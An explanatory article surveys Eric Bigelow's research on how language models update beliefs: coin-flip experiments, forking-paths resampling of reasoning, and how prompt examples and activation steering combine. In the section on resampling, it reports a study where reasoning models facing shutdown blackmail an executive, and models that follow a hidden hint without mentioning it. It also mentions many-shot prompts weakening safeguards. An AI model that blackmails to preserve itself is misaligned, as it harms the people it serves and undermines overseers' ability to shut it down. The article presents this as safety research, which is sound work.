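# Eric Bigelow's research on language models as belief-updating systems

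## Studying a language model as a psychologist would: the coin-flip experiments

Eric Bigelow is a cognitive scientist who studies large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. He trained in psychology at Harvard, where he wrote his 2026 doctoral thesis, *Towards a Cognitive Science of Large Language Models*. He has also worked with Goodfire, a company that researches the inner workings of neural networks; Summify's *Eric Bigelow*, a short machine-written profile, lists him as a fellow there. The earliest work in the bibliography *Eric J. Bigelow* is a 2016 paper on inferring priors, or starting assumptions, in cognitive models. His research on language models addresses a similar question: what can a researcher infer about the hypotheses behind a model's output from only what it writes in response to different prompts?

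A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, it computes a very large set of numbers, called activations, and turns them into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that govern this computation. The weights stay fixed after training, but the model's behavior can still change because of what is in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a model that reads three English words, each followed by its French translation, will usually translate a fourth.

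Bigelow analyzes in-context learning with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The rule multiplies a hypothesis's prior (its probability before the evidence) by its likelihood (how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true). Rescaling these products so that they add up to one across all hypotheses gives each hypothesis's posterior, or revised probability. For a language model, the evidence is the prompt, and the hypotheses are latent concepts, which are unobserved explanations of the text so far, such as "this sequence repeats 011". A model's "belief" in a latent concept here means the probability that a researcher infers the model assigns to it, and the term implies nothing about whether the model is conscious.

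Priors from training can affect a language model's behavior in odd ways. The Princeton psychologist Tom Griffiths gave an example at a seminar covered in Harvard Magazine's *Studying ChatGPT Like a Psychologist* (2024). GPT-4 could decode text in which every letter had moved 13 places along the alphabet, but failed when the shift was 12. The two tasks are equally hard for anyone who counts letters. But people on the internet often use the 13-place shift to hide spoilers and puzzle answers, and seldom use the 12-place shift, so the model's training text contained more examples of the 13-place shift.

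Cognitive scientists often sort explanations into three levels, following the neuroscientist David Marr. Explanations at the computational level describe the problem a system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps the system uses, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry them out. Ku, Griffiths and colleagues proposed applying these levels to language models in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025). Bayes' rule belongs to the computational level because it specifies what an ideal reasoner would conclude, but not how a particular system reaches its conclusions.

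In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2024) called their approach Cognitive Interpretability and placed it between two established ways of studying models. They compared benchmarks, which score a model's answers as right or wrong, to behaviorist psychology. They compared mechanistic interpretability, which traces behavior to circuits (small groups of connected components inside the network), to neurobiology. They proposed to fill the gap between the two, as cognitive science does in the study of people, by varying the prompt, recording how the output changes, and modeling the latent concepts that would explain the change. They kept the definition deliberately loose and did not assume that a model's processes resemble a person's. The term later came to cover more than behavioral methods. A December 2025 workshop on the subject at NeurIPS,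 a large machine-learning conference, also covered the internal processes behind behavior (CogInterp, 2025). NeurIPS lists Bigelow first among the workshop's eight organizers.

### What people take for random

The 2024 study took its subject from psychology. A fair coin is equally likely to produce the sequences TTHTHHTH and HTTTTTTT, each with probability 1 in 256, yet most people think the first looks more random. People tend to find long streaks suspicious and to expect more switching between heads and tails than a real coin produces. A related bias is the gambler's fallacy, which is the expectation that a streak will reverse. *CogBias* (2026) notes that researchers have documented it in casinos and in judges' decisions.

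Griffiths and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that such judgments are a sensible answer to a different question. Instead of asking how probable a sequence is, people may ask whether a random process or a regular one more likely produced it. In symbols, the randomness of a sequence x is

log P(x | random) − log P(x | non-random).

The first term is easy to calculate, because a fair coin gives any sequence of n flips a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ. The second adds up the probabilities of all the short computer programs that could print the sequence, with shorter programs more probable. "One H, then seven Ts" is a short description, so HTTTTTTT is fairly probable under the non-random hypothesis and scores low on randomness. TTHTHHTH has no description that short, so it scores higher. If we use base-2 logarithms and count only the shortest program, the measure is the length of that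 program minus the length of the sequence. No procedure can find the shortest program in every case, so researchers consider a limited family of regular processes.

The measure describes people's judgments of randomness fairly well. In *auto-psych*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) had an AI system design and run nine online experiments, each with 40 participants who chose the more random of two sequences. A simplified version of the Griffiths–Tenenbaum account fitted the choices better than three other theories from the literature. The system then found models that fitted better still. The best one compares a sequence's share of heads and its rate of switching with a mental prototype, and it accounted for 66% of the variation in average choices, against 56% for the older account.

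Coin flips are useful for studying language models for two reasons. First, no single sequence is the correct reply to a request for random flips, so researchers ask what process the model's output resembles. Second, each flip has only two outcomes, so a researcher can list every possible continuation several flips ahead and read off the model's probability for each.

### Coin flips from GPT-3.5

The study mainly tested text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI had withdrawn by January 2024.

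In the generation task, Bigelow and colleagues asked each model for 1,000 flips of a weighted coin and stated the percentage of heads and tails. They used 13 weights, from 5% to 95% tails, and collected 200 sequences from each model at each weight, keeping the first 50 flips. On average, GPT-3.5 produced more tails when asked for a higher percentage of tails. But the proportion of tails varied less from one sequence to the next than a real coin's would, and the longest streaks were too short, much as when people make up coin flips.

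A simple model of limited memory reproduced part of this. In the team's Window Average model, the probability of tails is twice the target probability minus the share of tails among the last five flips, kept between zero and one. For a target of 0.5, four tails in the last five flips lower the chance of another to 0.2, and five tails lower it to zero. The model matched GPT-3.5 better than an ideal coin did, but GPT-3.5 also repeated certain stretches of 20 flips more often than a five-flip memory would predict. Some of those may be memorized text. But most stretches were rare and the team found thousands of different ones, so GPT-3.5 is unlikely to have recalled them wholesale from its training data.

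When the request specified a probability of exactly 50%, GPT-3.5 and the later models mostly alternated between heads and tails. They did not do this at 49% or 51%, and the difference has no simple explanation. Fifty flips are too few to distinguish a 50% coin from a 51% coin, so the change must come from the wording of the request rather than the probabilities it describes. Replacing "weighted" with "fair" or "unweighted" made no difference. Because of the alternation at 50%, Bigelow and colleagues reported their main results at 51%.

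Two earlier models, text-davinci-001 and -002, produced heavily biased sequences whatever the request. A version of ChatGPT showed no clear gambler's fallacy and drifted into repeating tails when asked for more than half tails. GPT-4 followed the stated probabilities closely, with even less variation than GPT-3.5 and a milder aversion to streaks. Among 13 open models, which anyone can download, those with more than about 50 billion parameters behaved roughly like GPT-3.5.

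Newer models have the same problem. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on choosing between two letters with stated probabilities. Each model made ten choices in a row with a record of its earlier ones. When told to choose each letter half the time, five of the six switched letters on 80–99% of consecutive choices, whereas independent coin flips would switch on about half. All 48 sequences from one model, Gemma 4, contained exactly five of each letter, a split that a fair coin gives about a quarter of the time. This pattern looks like an exaggerated gambler's fallacy, or like the earlier heads-tails alternation at 50%. Access to a random-number tool cut the average error from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less.

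Models fail in a different way when each sample comes from a separate request. In *UnpredictaBench*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) asked models for one sample at a time from 448 random processes, 100 times each, and tested whether the samples could have come from the right distribution. No model passed on more than 40% of the problems. GPT-5.4 passed on about 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on about 5%, less than one small open model. Abaskohi and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that training a raw model to be an assistant makes it worse at producing random numbers. This seems to conflict with the 2024 study, where only the more heavily trained assistants produced convincing random sequences. But both findings can be true, because a model may write one varied sequence on request and still give nearly the same sequence to everyone who asks.

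### From "random" to "non-random"

The second half of the study used repeating patterns. In the judgment task, Bigelow and colleagues showed a model a sequence of flips and asked whether a random process or a non-random algorithm had produced it. They used nine patterns between two and five flips long, such as 01, 011 and 00101, and repeated each for up to 100 flips. For short sequences, GPT-3.5 gave "random" a high probability. Past a length that varied by pattern, the probability dropped steeply to near zero.

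To check whether length alone caused the drop, the team also tested 20 sequences from a simulated fair coin. For these, the average probability of "random" leveled off at about 0.6. So the repetition matters, although 0.6 is low for sequences that were in fact random.

They also measured the same learning in generated flips. After a stretch of 011011011…, they computed the total probability that the model gave to continuations matching the pattern. A continuation may start at any point in the cycle, so three of the 64 possible six-flip sequences match (011011, 110110 and 101101). A model that simulated a fair coin would therefore score 3/64, or about 5%. Scores for GPT-3.5 models started low and rose as the context grew, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct came close to 100%. On longer patterns, text-davinci-003's scores rose more smoothly and did not reach 100%.

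The judgment results do not hold across all models and pattern lengths. Most earlier OpenAI models showed no such learning, but the smallest one, text-ada-001, produced S-shaped curves for every pattern, with a transition near 50 flips and a peak probability of only about 0.5. Of the open models, only a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 2 gave judgments like those of GPT-3.5. With patterns of 8 to 12 flips, even text-davinci-003 did not switch cleanly in many cases.

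### Does a sharp switch mean that the model picks one hypothesis?

A Bayesian reasoner with several hypotheses can predict by model averaging, which weights each hypothesis's prediction by its posterior probability, or by model selection, which finds the most probable hypothesis and predicts as if it were certain. Bigelow and colleagues argued that averaging would produce gradual change and selection a sudden one, and that the sharp curves therefore supported selection.

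This difference matters for safety, as Bigelow and his colleagues pointed out. Under selection, one more example in a prompt could change a model's behavior with almost no warning, whereas averaging would first make the new behavior a little more likely, so someone who sampled enough outputs could see the change coming.

Suppose a sequence of flips comes from either a fair coin or a repeating pattern, and the pattern has a prior probability of 0.01. Each flip that matches the pattern doubles the odds in its favor, because the pattern predicts that flip with certainty and the coin gives it a probability of one half. The odds start at 1 to 99 and reach 2ⁿ/99 after n matching flips, so the pattern becomes more probable than the coin at the seventh flip. The table gives the probability that each method then assigns to the next flip in the pattern.

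| Matching flips seen | Odds of pattern to coin | Averaging | Selection | Soft selection (τ = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 1.29 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 10.3 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Selection jumps at a single flip, but averaging also produces an S-shaped curve. Belief in the pattern rises from 10% to 90% in a little over six flips, whatever the prior; a smaller prior only delays the rise. That would look abrupt on an axis of 100 flips. The judgment task shows this more directly, because the probability of answering "random" can be the posterior for the coin. In this example, it falls from 0.61 at six flips to 0.09 at ten without any selection.

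The illustration in the paper's Appendix D makes averaging look slower than it is. It compares a fair coin with the pattern 01, using priors of 0.75 and 0.25. With those numbers, the pattern becomes more probable than the coin by the second flip, and after five flips averaging gives the pattern's next flip a probability of 0.96. The figure, however, runs to 100 flips and shows averaging as a steady, gradual climb, which the stated likelihoods do not produce.

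Because real models' curves are not vertical steps, Bigelow and colleagues added a compromise, the soft selection in the table's last column. It raises each posterior to a power τ before averaging. When τ is 1, this is ordinary averaging, and as τ grows, it approaches strict selection. It is therefore more useful to ask how steep a measured curve is compared with exact averaging, and an S shape alone is not enough to tell. The steepness also depends on how predictions are scored. A model that gives each correct flip a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, gets six in a row with a probability of 0.26. At 0.95 per flip, this rises to 0.74. A score based on six-flip continuations can therefore rise faster than the flip-by-flip predictions.

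Very late transitions are another difficulty, because if each flip doubled the odds of the pattern, a switch at 50 flips, as in text-ada-001, would imply a prior of about one in a million billion. Each flip probably raises the odds by less than that. Bigelow's later work fits a formula for S-shaped learning curves instead of arguing from their shape.

More recent evidence on steepness comes from *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), which compared seven open models with exact Bayesian updating on flips from biased coins. If every coin weight is equally likely at the outset, the correct probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(t + 2), where h is the number of heads in the first t flips. Smaller models' predictions stayed too close to 0.5, while larger models' predictions were often too close to 0 or 1.

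Those models moved further than averaging predicts, but selection does not predict the overshoot either. After 75 heads in 100 flips, averaging gives 0.745 and choosing the single best-fitting coin gives 0.75, and neither is close to 1. The larger models may be favoring the more common outcome, which is a simpler error than choosing one hypothesis about the coin. These models also saw random flips rather than a fixed pattern, so the result is only indirect evidence about the 2024 curves.

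### Could the model just be copying?

There is a simpler explanation for the pattern results. Language models contain components called induction heads, which find earlier text resembling the current text and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. A model with these components could continue 011011 correctly without comparing a coin and a program as possible sources of the sequence, and its confidence would grow with the number of earlier matches.

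Bigelow and colleagues tested one version of this worry, that a long repetition overrides the rest of the prompt. They took ten multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark, and added a run of alternating heads and tails after "Answer:". For most questions, GPT-3.5 still gave a high probability to the answer letters, even after hundreds of tokens of flips. In a few cases it switched sharply to producing more flips, though in all but one of these the answer letters still had a 5–20% chance at each step. Repetition alone therefore does not force the model to keep repeating. But the model could still be copying in the coin-flip prompts, where copying would not conflict with the task because the task itself calls for more flips.

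The judgment task is harder to explain by copying. "Random" and "non-random" are not flips, so repeating whatever came after the last 011 cannot produce either answer. The model has to connect the regularity of the sequence with a word that describes it. But it could do this in a shallow way, by detecting that the next flip is easy to copy and using that as a cue for "non-random", without representing the rule "repeat 011" as a hypothesis with a prior.

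Copying may be compatible with the Bayesian account. Many long matches earlier in a sequence are good evidence that the sequence repeats, so a network could approximate Bayes' rule using components that copy. The two accounts would then describe the network at different levels of Marr's scheme, and researchers would need evidence from activations to establish which components carry out the computation.

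## Finding where a generated answer is decided: the forking-paths experiments

In the coin-flip experiments, researchers could infer a model's beliefs from the next few tokens it would write. Useful answers are usually much longer. Models often solve problems better when they first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, and the final answer then depends on dozens or hundreds of earlier tokens.

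This makes confidence in a final answer hard to interpret. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) describe a question that required GPT-3.5 to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was also the most common one when the team sampled many responses from the start. But in the response they studied, the model wrote "Mia" early on, after which nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. At the end of the text, the model gave Mia Sara a probability near 100%, and it reported similar confidence when asked. Neither number shows that the answer was undecided until a single early token.

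A model's token probabilities depend only on the text so far, and the only randomness is in sampling each token. If continuations sampled from the same position end in different answers, the text up to that position does not determine the answer, which still depends on tokens sampled later.

### How Forking Paths Analysis works

The team's method, Forking Paths Analysis, finds these draws in five steps:

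1. Generate a base text by taking the most probable token at every step.
2. Stop at each token and list every candidate for that position with a probability of at least 0.05, up to a maximum of ten.
3. Put each candidate in that position and sample 30 continuations from it.
4. Extract the final answer from each continuation. (A second model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, did this.)
5. Combine the answers, giving each candidate's branch a weight equal to the candidate's probability. The result is the outcome distribution at that position.

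Suppose that one candidate has a probability of 0.6 and leads to answer A 90% of the time. Its rival has a probability of 0.4 and leads to A 10% of the time. The outcome distribution then gives A a probability of

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

This 58% combines branches that differ by 80 percentage points. If the base text takes the first candidate, A's share of the outcome distribution rises to 90% at the next position, a jump of 32 points. A position with such a jump is called a forking point, and the token that causes it is a forking token.

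Now suppose the candidates are "big" and "large", each with a probability of 0.5, and A follows 58% of the time after either. The outcome distribution is the same as before and the next token is slightly less certain, but the choice has no effect on the answer. Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty about the next token, is therefore a poor guide to forks. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of "company" and "company's", which entropy-based methods can mistake for a fork. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) describes a mathematics solution in which six of the ten positions that scored highest on an entropy-based measure came after the answer was settled.

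Bigelow and colleagues interpret the outcome distribution as the model's degree of belief in each answer. It resembles an ideal Bayesian's beliefs in one respect. Its current value is the average of the values it could take after the next token, weighted by their probabilities. But this is true by definition for any program that samples text one token at a time, so it isn't evidence that the model follows Bayes' rule.

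As written, the 2024 formula also weights each sampled continuation by its own probability. This is questionable because sampling already makes probable continuations appear more often, so the weighting counts their probability twice and can let a few of them dominate the estimate. An unweighted count of the answers within each branch would avoid the problem.

### Forks in GPT-3.5's answers

Bigelow and colleagues presented the study at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in April 2025. They tested one GPT-3.5 model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, on about 30 examples from each of seven tasks in four domains.

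| Domain | Task | Texts with a change point | Mean survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic reasoning | CoinFlip (is the coin still heads up?) | 0% | 0.20 |
| Symbolic reasoning | LastLetter (join the last letters of four names) | 63% | 0.30 |
| Mathematics | AQuA (multiple-choice word problems) | 30% | 0.33 |
| Mathematics | GSM8k (word problems with open answers) | 27% | 0.18 |
| Complex questions | MMLU (exam questions) | 43% | 0.13 |
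| Complex questions | HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 32% | 0.26 |
| Stories | StoryCloze (a story with one of two set endings) | 7% | 0.27 |

The third column comes from a change-point analysis. The team reduced each outcome distribution to a single number, its distance from the distribution at the start of the text. They then used a statistical model to fit straight segments to the curve of these distances and estimate the probability of abrupt breaks between segments. A text counted as having a change point if one or more breaks were at least nine times as probable as none. Because the analysis uses only distance from the start, it can miss a switch between two answers that are equally far from the starting distribution.

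These percentages cover different kinds of events. In CoinFlip, GPT-3.5's answer was usually certain from the first token. In LastLetter, many of the changes came only when the model wrote out the answer, and such forks are much less interesting than an early mistake. In the stories, the distribution often shifted gradually from one ending to the other.

Some forks fell on tokens that obviously matter to the answer. In one physics problem, GPT-3.5 wrote an equation whose value is 8.9, the correct choice, but for the first digit of the result it gave "9" a probability of 54% and "8" only 29%. It wrote 9.8, and the outcome distribution then concentrated on that wrong answer. Other forks fell on tokens that didn't seem relevant to the problem. In a GSM8k question about energy use, the most common final answer was $3,528 if an opening parenthesis followed "weekly consumption", but $504 if the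 next word was "by". Both were wrong, although the correct answer had been the most probable one at the start. Bigelow and colleagues also found a fork between a space and a colon. Many of the clearest forking tokens had high probabilities, so forks were not just cases where an improbable token led the model to a different answer.

Punctuation may matter because it limits what the sentence can mention next. In an example from *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026), a small Llama model put a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the birthday host out of its calculation. When the researchers weakened the model's bias toward common tokens, it wrote "invited" instead of the comma, included the host and got the right answer. This change also affected the rest of the text, so the example does not isolate the comma's effect.

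The change-point analysis follows only the base text. For the table's last column, the team estimated how likely the model was to get through a whole text without drawing a token that would greatly change the outcome. At each position, they added up the probabilities of all such tokens to get a hazard, *h*. With two possible answers, their threshold was a swing of about 42 percentage points. The probability of getting through the whole text, called the survival rate, is the product of (1 − *h*) over all positions. The paper prints a different formula, apparently by mistake, since it would not give the falling curves in its plots. Even a hazard of 2% per token gives a survival rate of only 0.13 after 100 tokens.

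The low survival rate for CoinFlip is puzzling because its outcome distributions barely moved. Across all tasks, the results of the two analyses were almost uncorrelated, and Bigelow and colleagues concluded that they detect different forks. That may be right, since a base text never takes the rare branches that the survival rate includes. But noise could also be responsible, because the comparison uses 30 continuations per branch, a few of which may carry most of the weight, and every false alarm lowers the survival rate for the rest of the text.

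### Which forks remain with more samples?

If an answer's true probability is 0.5 and there is only one likely next token, the standard error of the estimate from S continuations is √(0.5 × 0.5 / S), or about 0.09 for 30 continuations and 0.035 for 200. With 30 continuations, sampling noise alone would make roughly one in six pairs of neighboring positions differ by 20 percentage points or more, while with 200 it would almost never do so.

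In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with far more samples. They used 100 MMLU questions and two models with 8 billion parameters each. They resampled the Llama 3 model at every token, and the DeepSeek reasoning model at every sentence because its texts are longer. With 200 continuations per branch, this took 1.77 billion tokens, or nearly 9 million per text. Silico, an AI agent from Goodfire, carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction.

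With hundreds of samples, most fluctuations vanished. The outcome distribution stayed flat or drifted slowly over long stretches, and sharp changes remained at a few forking points. The team also compared independent estimates of the same distribution and plotted the logarithm of the difference between them against the logarithm of the sample size. If sampling noise alone caused the difference, the slope would be −0.5. It was −0.49 for two questions with 1,000 continuations per branch, and between −0.46 and −0.48 on the full set.

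This match is weaker evidence for smoothness than it seems, because the continuations from any one position are independent draws, and their average would converge at this rate even if the outcome distribution jumped at every token. The heavily sampled curves are better evidence, as is the fact that borrowing data from neighboring positions makes estimates more accurate.

The team's smoothing method relies on this borrowing. It first looks for change points and splits the text there. Within each segment, it pools the answer counts from nearby positions, giving closer ones more weight, and never pools across a split. It sets its parameters by checking how well part of the data predicts the rest. With 30 continuations per branch at every fourth token, the smoothed estimates were roughly as good as raw ones from 100 continuations, a gain equivalent to having about 3.3 times as many samples.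 The gain was fivefold with five continuations and disappeared with 100.

The method also produces intervals that should contain the true value 90% of the time. On the two questions used to develop the method, the intervals did so only 48–64% of the time, and Bigelow and colleagues advise against using them.

Smoothing helps least at the largest forks, which is a more serious limitation for anyone who wants to forecast abrupt changes. It improved estimates near forks that shifted at least 10% of the probability between answers. At a threshold of 15% it no longer helped, and at 20%, which 21 questions reached, it did slightly worse than the raw data. The analysis also effectively missed the forks when it sampled fewer positions, with 30 continuations at every sixteenth token. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's discussion of a roughly fourfold saving with no loss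 of accuracy in identifying forks.

### Resampling whole sentences

The compute needed to resample every token grows roughly with the square of a text's length, because doubling the length doubles both the number of positions and the length of the continuations. Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before answering, so other researchers have resampled sentences instead.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied 20 solutions, averaging 144 sentences, to ten hard mathematics problems. They sampled 100 continuations from each sentence and compared the answers that followed the original sentence with those that followed a replacement with a different meaning. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step affected the answer more than calculations did.

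One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was likely to answer 20, which is wrong, until it proposed converting the number to decimal first, in its thirteenth sentence. From there, far more continuations reached the correct answer, 19. Another test, which needs less computation, interrupts the model and makes it answer at once. It did not reveal the importance of this sentence because the model had not yet done the conversion.

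Interruptions may still be good enough for choosing where to resample. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* uses them to choose branching points when training models, which takes about 1% of the compute of a training step in mathematics. In tests before training, signals based on changes in the model's current answer tracked changes in its chance of success better than entropy did.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, applied resampling to a safety test. A model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The team took 20 texts from each of four reasoning models, all ending in the model blackmailing him. When they removed a sentence, the model often wrote the same idea again later, so they kept resampling until it no longer did. Removing statements such as "My survival takes precedence over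 other ethical considerations" had almost no effect on how often the models chose blackmail. Removing sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect. Someone reading only the text could easily have concluded the opposite. Macar and colleagues caution that self-preservation could still influence the model without appearing in its written reasoning.

The same study found that a hint can influence a model's answer without a clear fork. The team gave a model exam questions with a hint toward a wrong answer and chose responses that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied longer and longer portions of the reasoning in those responses into a prompt without the hint. The hinted answer usually became more common gradually, with no jump at any one sentence.

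### Uses and limits in safety evaluation

A safety evaluation that samples one response per prompt can miss a harmful response that a single different token would have led to. Resampling can reveal such responses and show where they branch off. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) proposes using resampling to find "toxic forking points", such as the place where a joke turns offensive.

Rare behavior is harder to catch. If all 30 continuations from a branch are harmless, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 10%. The analysis also never branches on tokens with a probability below the 0.05 cutoff, and these matter in a long text. A model with a 3% chance of a harmful turn at each of 50 positions would take at least one such turn 78% of the time. Many of the sampled continuations would include these turns, but the analysis could miss which tokens were responsible because it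 would not test them individually.

The method also needs a finished text, and the original version used about a million tokens per text. Macar and colleagues consider resampling better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring. Bigelow and colleagues hoped that a model's activations could one day predict forks without resampling, and *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (2025) later compared activations with outcome distributions.

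The heavily sampled results come only from small models answering multiple-choice questions, with continuations of at most 400 tokens for Llama and 1,536 for DeepSeek. An AI agent that works for hours may correct an early mistake, or make so many small choices that no single one matters much. Its results also rarely fall into four or five categories that a researcher can count.

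## How examples and steering jointly change behavior: the belief-dynamics experiments

Resampling can locate a sudden change in text that a model has already written. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) proposed a formula for predicting such changes before the text is written. They released the paper in November 2025 and revised it in March 2026, and ICML, a machine-learning conference, lists it for 2026.

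The study changes a trained model's behavior by combining examples in its prompt with activation steering, which alters the model's activations while it runs. Bigelow and colleagues argue that both methods change the model's belief in a latent concept, examples by supplying evidence for the concept and steering by changing its prior.

### What a steering vector is

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to those activations.

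The team made their vectors by comparing two sets of text. For a psychopathic persona, one set held questions followed by the answer that fits the persona, and the other held questions followed by the opposite answer. They recorded the activations at the last token of each text, in one chosen layer, and averaged them within each set. The steering vector *d* is the difference between the two averages:

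d = average with the concept − average without it.

Averaging removes most of what is specific to individual questions, so the difference should mainly reflect the persona. To steer the model on a new question, the team added *m* times *d* to the activations in the same layer. A positive *m* pushes the model toward the persona, and a negative *m* pushes it away. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering worked best in layer 12 and had no clear effect in most other layers.

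### Deriving the formula

Suppose that the target concept is a persona and that the only alternative is its absence. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of the persona by a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the two concepts predict the examples. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition:

log o = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio.

The logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−log o)), converts log odds back into a probability. Log odds of 0 correspond to 50%, log odds of 2 to 88%, and log odds of −4 to about 2%. (Some of the paper's equations have the opposite sign inside this function, but its final formula matches the standard version.)

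Each example in the prompt is a question with the answer that fits the persona. For a language model, the evidence for the persona grows more slowly than the number of examples, N, because later examples add less than earlier ones. Earlier studies found that a model's loss on the nth example, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the right answer, falls roughly in proportion to n^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. Summed over N examples, this loss is roughly proportional to N^(1−α), so Bigelow and colleagues write the evidence as γN^(1−α). With α = 0.5, four times as many examples supply twice as much evidence. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, who later applied the formula to another task in *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), attribute the diminishing returns to correlated observations, meaning that later answers from a persona mostly repeat what earlier ones showed.

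This slowdown does not follow from Bayes' rule, and the derivation is not fully consistent. Once the persona is nearly certain, the loss in the final formula shrinks much faster than any power of N. It is safer to treat the term as an empirical correction.

For steering, the team relied on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent a concept as a direction among their activations. If the log odds of the persona rise in proportion to how far the activations lie along *d*, then adding *m* times *d* always raises them by the same amount, whatever the prompt contains. Together, these steps give

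log o = a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

- *o* is the odds of the persona against its absence.
- *m* is the steering strength, and *a* is the change in log odds per unit of strength.
- *b* is the log prior odds, without steering or examples.
- *N* is the number of examples, and *γ* sets how much evidence they supply.
- *α* sets how quickly the value of further examples declines.

The transition point N* is the number of examples at which the two concepts are equally probable, so that log o = 0. Solving for N gives

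N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

With illustrative values of a = 2, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, N* is 4² = 16 without steering. It falls to 2² = 4 at m = 1 and rises to 5² = 25 at m = −0.5. At m = 2 the steering cancels the prior, so N* is 0. The table gives the probability of the persona's answer.

| Examples | m = −0.5 | m = 0 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
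| 16 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 64 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Raising the steering strength from −0.5 to 1 increases the probability by 61 percentage points with 16 examples, but by about 5 points with 64.

### How well the formula fits

The main experiments used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions asking whether the model would make a given statement. The sets covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The answer that fit the persona was "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so a general tendency to say yes could not be mistaken for adopting the persona.

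The team used 25 different numbers of examples, from 0 to 128, and fitted the formula to 29 steering strengths. For each combination, they sampled 100 sequences of examples and averaged the probability of the persona's answer. They fitted the four parameters *a*, *b*, *γ* and *α* to the resulting 725 averages for each model and persona. To test the formula, they left out two or three neighboring strengths in each of ten rounds and predicted the averages at those strengths from the rest of the data.

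| Test | Correlation for behavior | Correlation for N* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | not given |
| High-prior traits | 0.87 | not given |
| Flipped sentiment labels | 0.96 | not given |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama model began to match the personas after only a few examples. For high-prior traits, which models readily show without help, such as an interest in science, belief sometimes rose more sharply or leveled off earlier than the formula predicts. The sentiment task took many more examples, because the model had to learn a scrambled use of the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" for financial sentences.

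The formula fails when steering is strong. Beyond a threshold that differed between personas, the probability of the persona's answer moved back toward chance (50%), even in prompts with very many examples. In another model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect on behavior. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that phi-4-mini may represent belief nonlinearly or may not represent these concepts at all, or that their method for making steering vectors may be at fault.

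### What the formula can forecast

Earlier work has shown that prompts with many examples can weaken a model's safeguards. Bigelow and colleagues write that behavior might change suddenly once the number of examples or the strength of the steering passes some threshold, and that predicting these points "may prove to be an essential tool" for controlling models safely.

Their tests support a narrower claim. Most of the held-out strengths lie between strengths used in the fit, often only 0.1 from the nearest one, so the predictions mainly fill gaps in a smooth surface. At each strength used in the fit, the data cover the full range of example counts, up to 128, so the team did not test whether data from short prompts can predict a transition in a longer one. They also did not test whether parameters from one persona carry over to another.

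Extrapolation could easily go wrong. In the worked example, raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 doubles N* without steering, from 16 to 32. The two values of α would be hard to tell apart from the first few examples alone, because the persona's probability would still be low in both cases.

The correlations can also be high when a prediction misplaces the transition, because many of the averages lie on long plateaus near 0 or 1. If half of the true values were 0 and half were 1, a prediction that put 5% of cases on the wrong plateau would still have a correlation of about 0.9. By that standard, 0.98 is a close fit, but 0.87 is less impressive than it looks. The results for N* test the transition directly, but the correlation there would be perfect even if every predicted N* were twice the true one.

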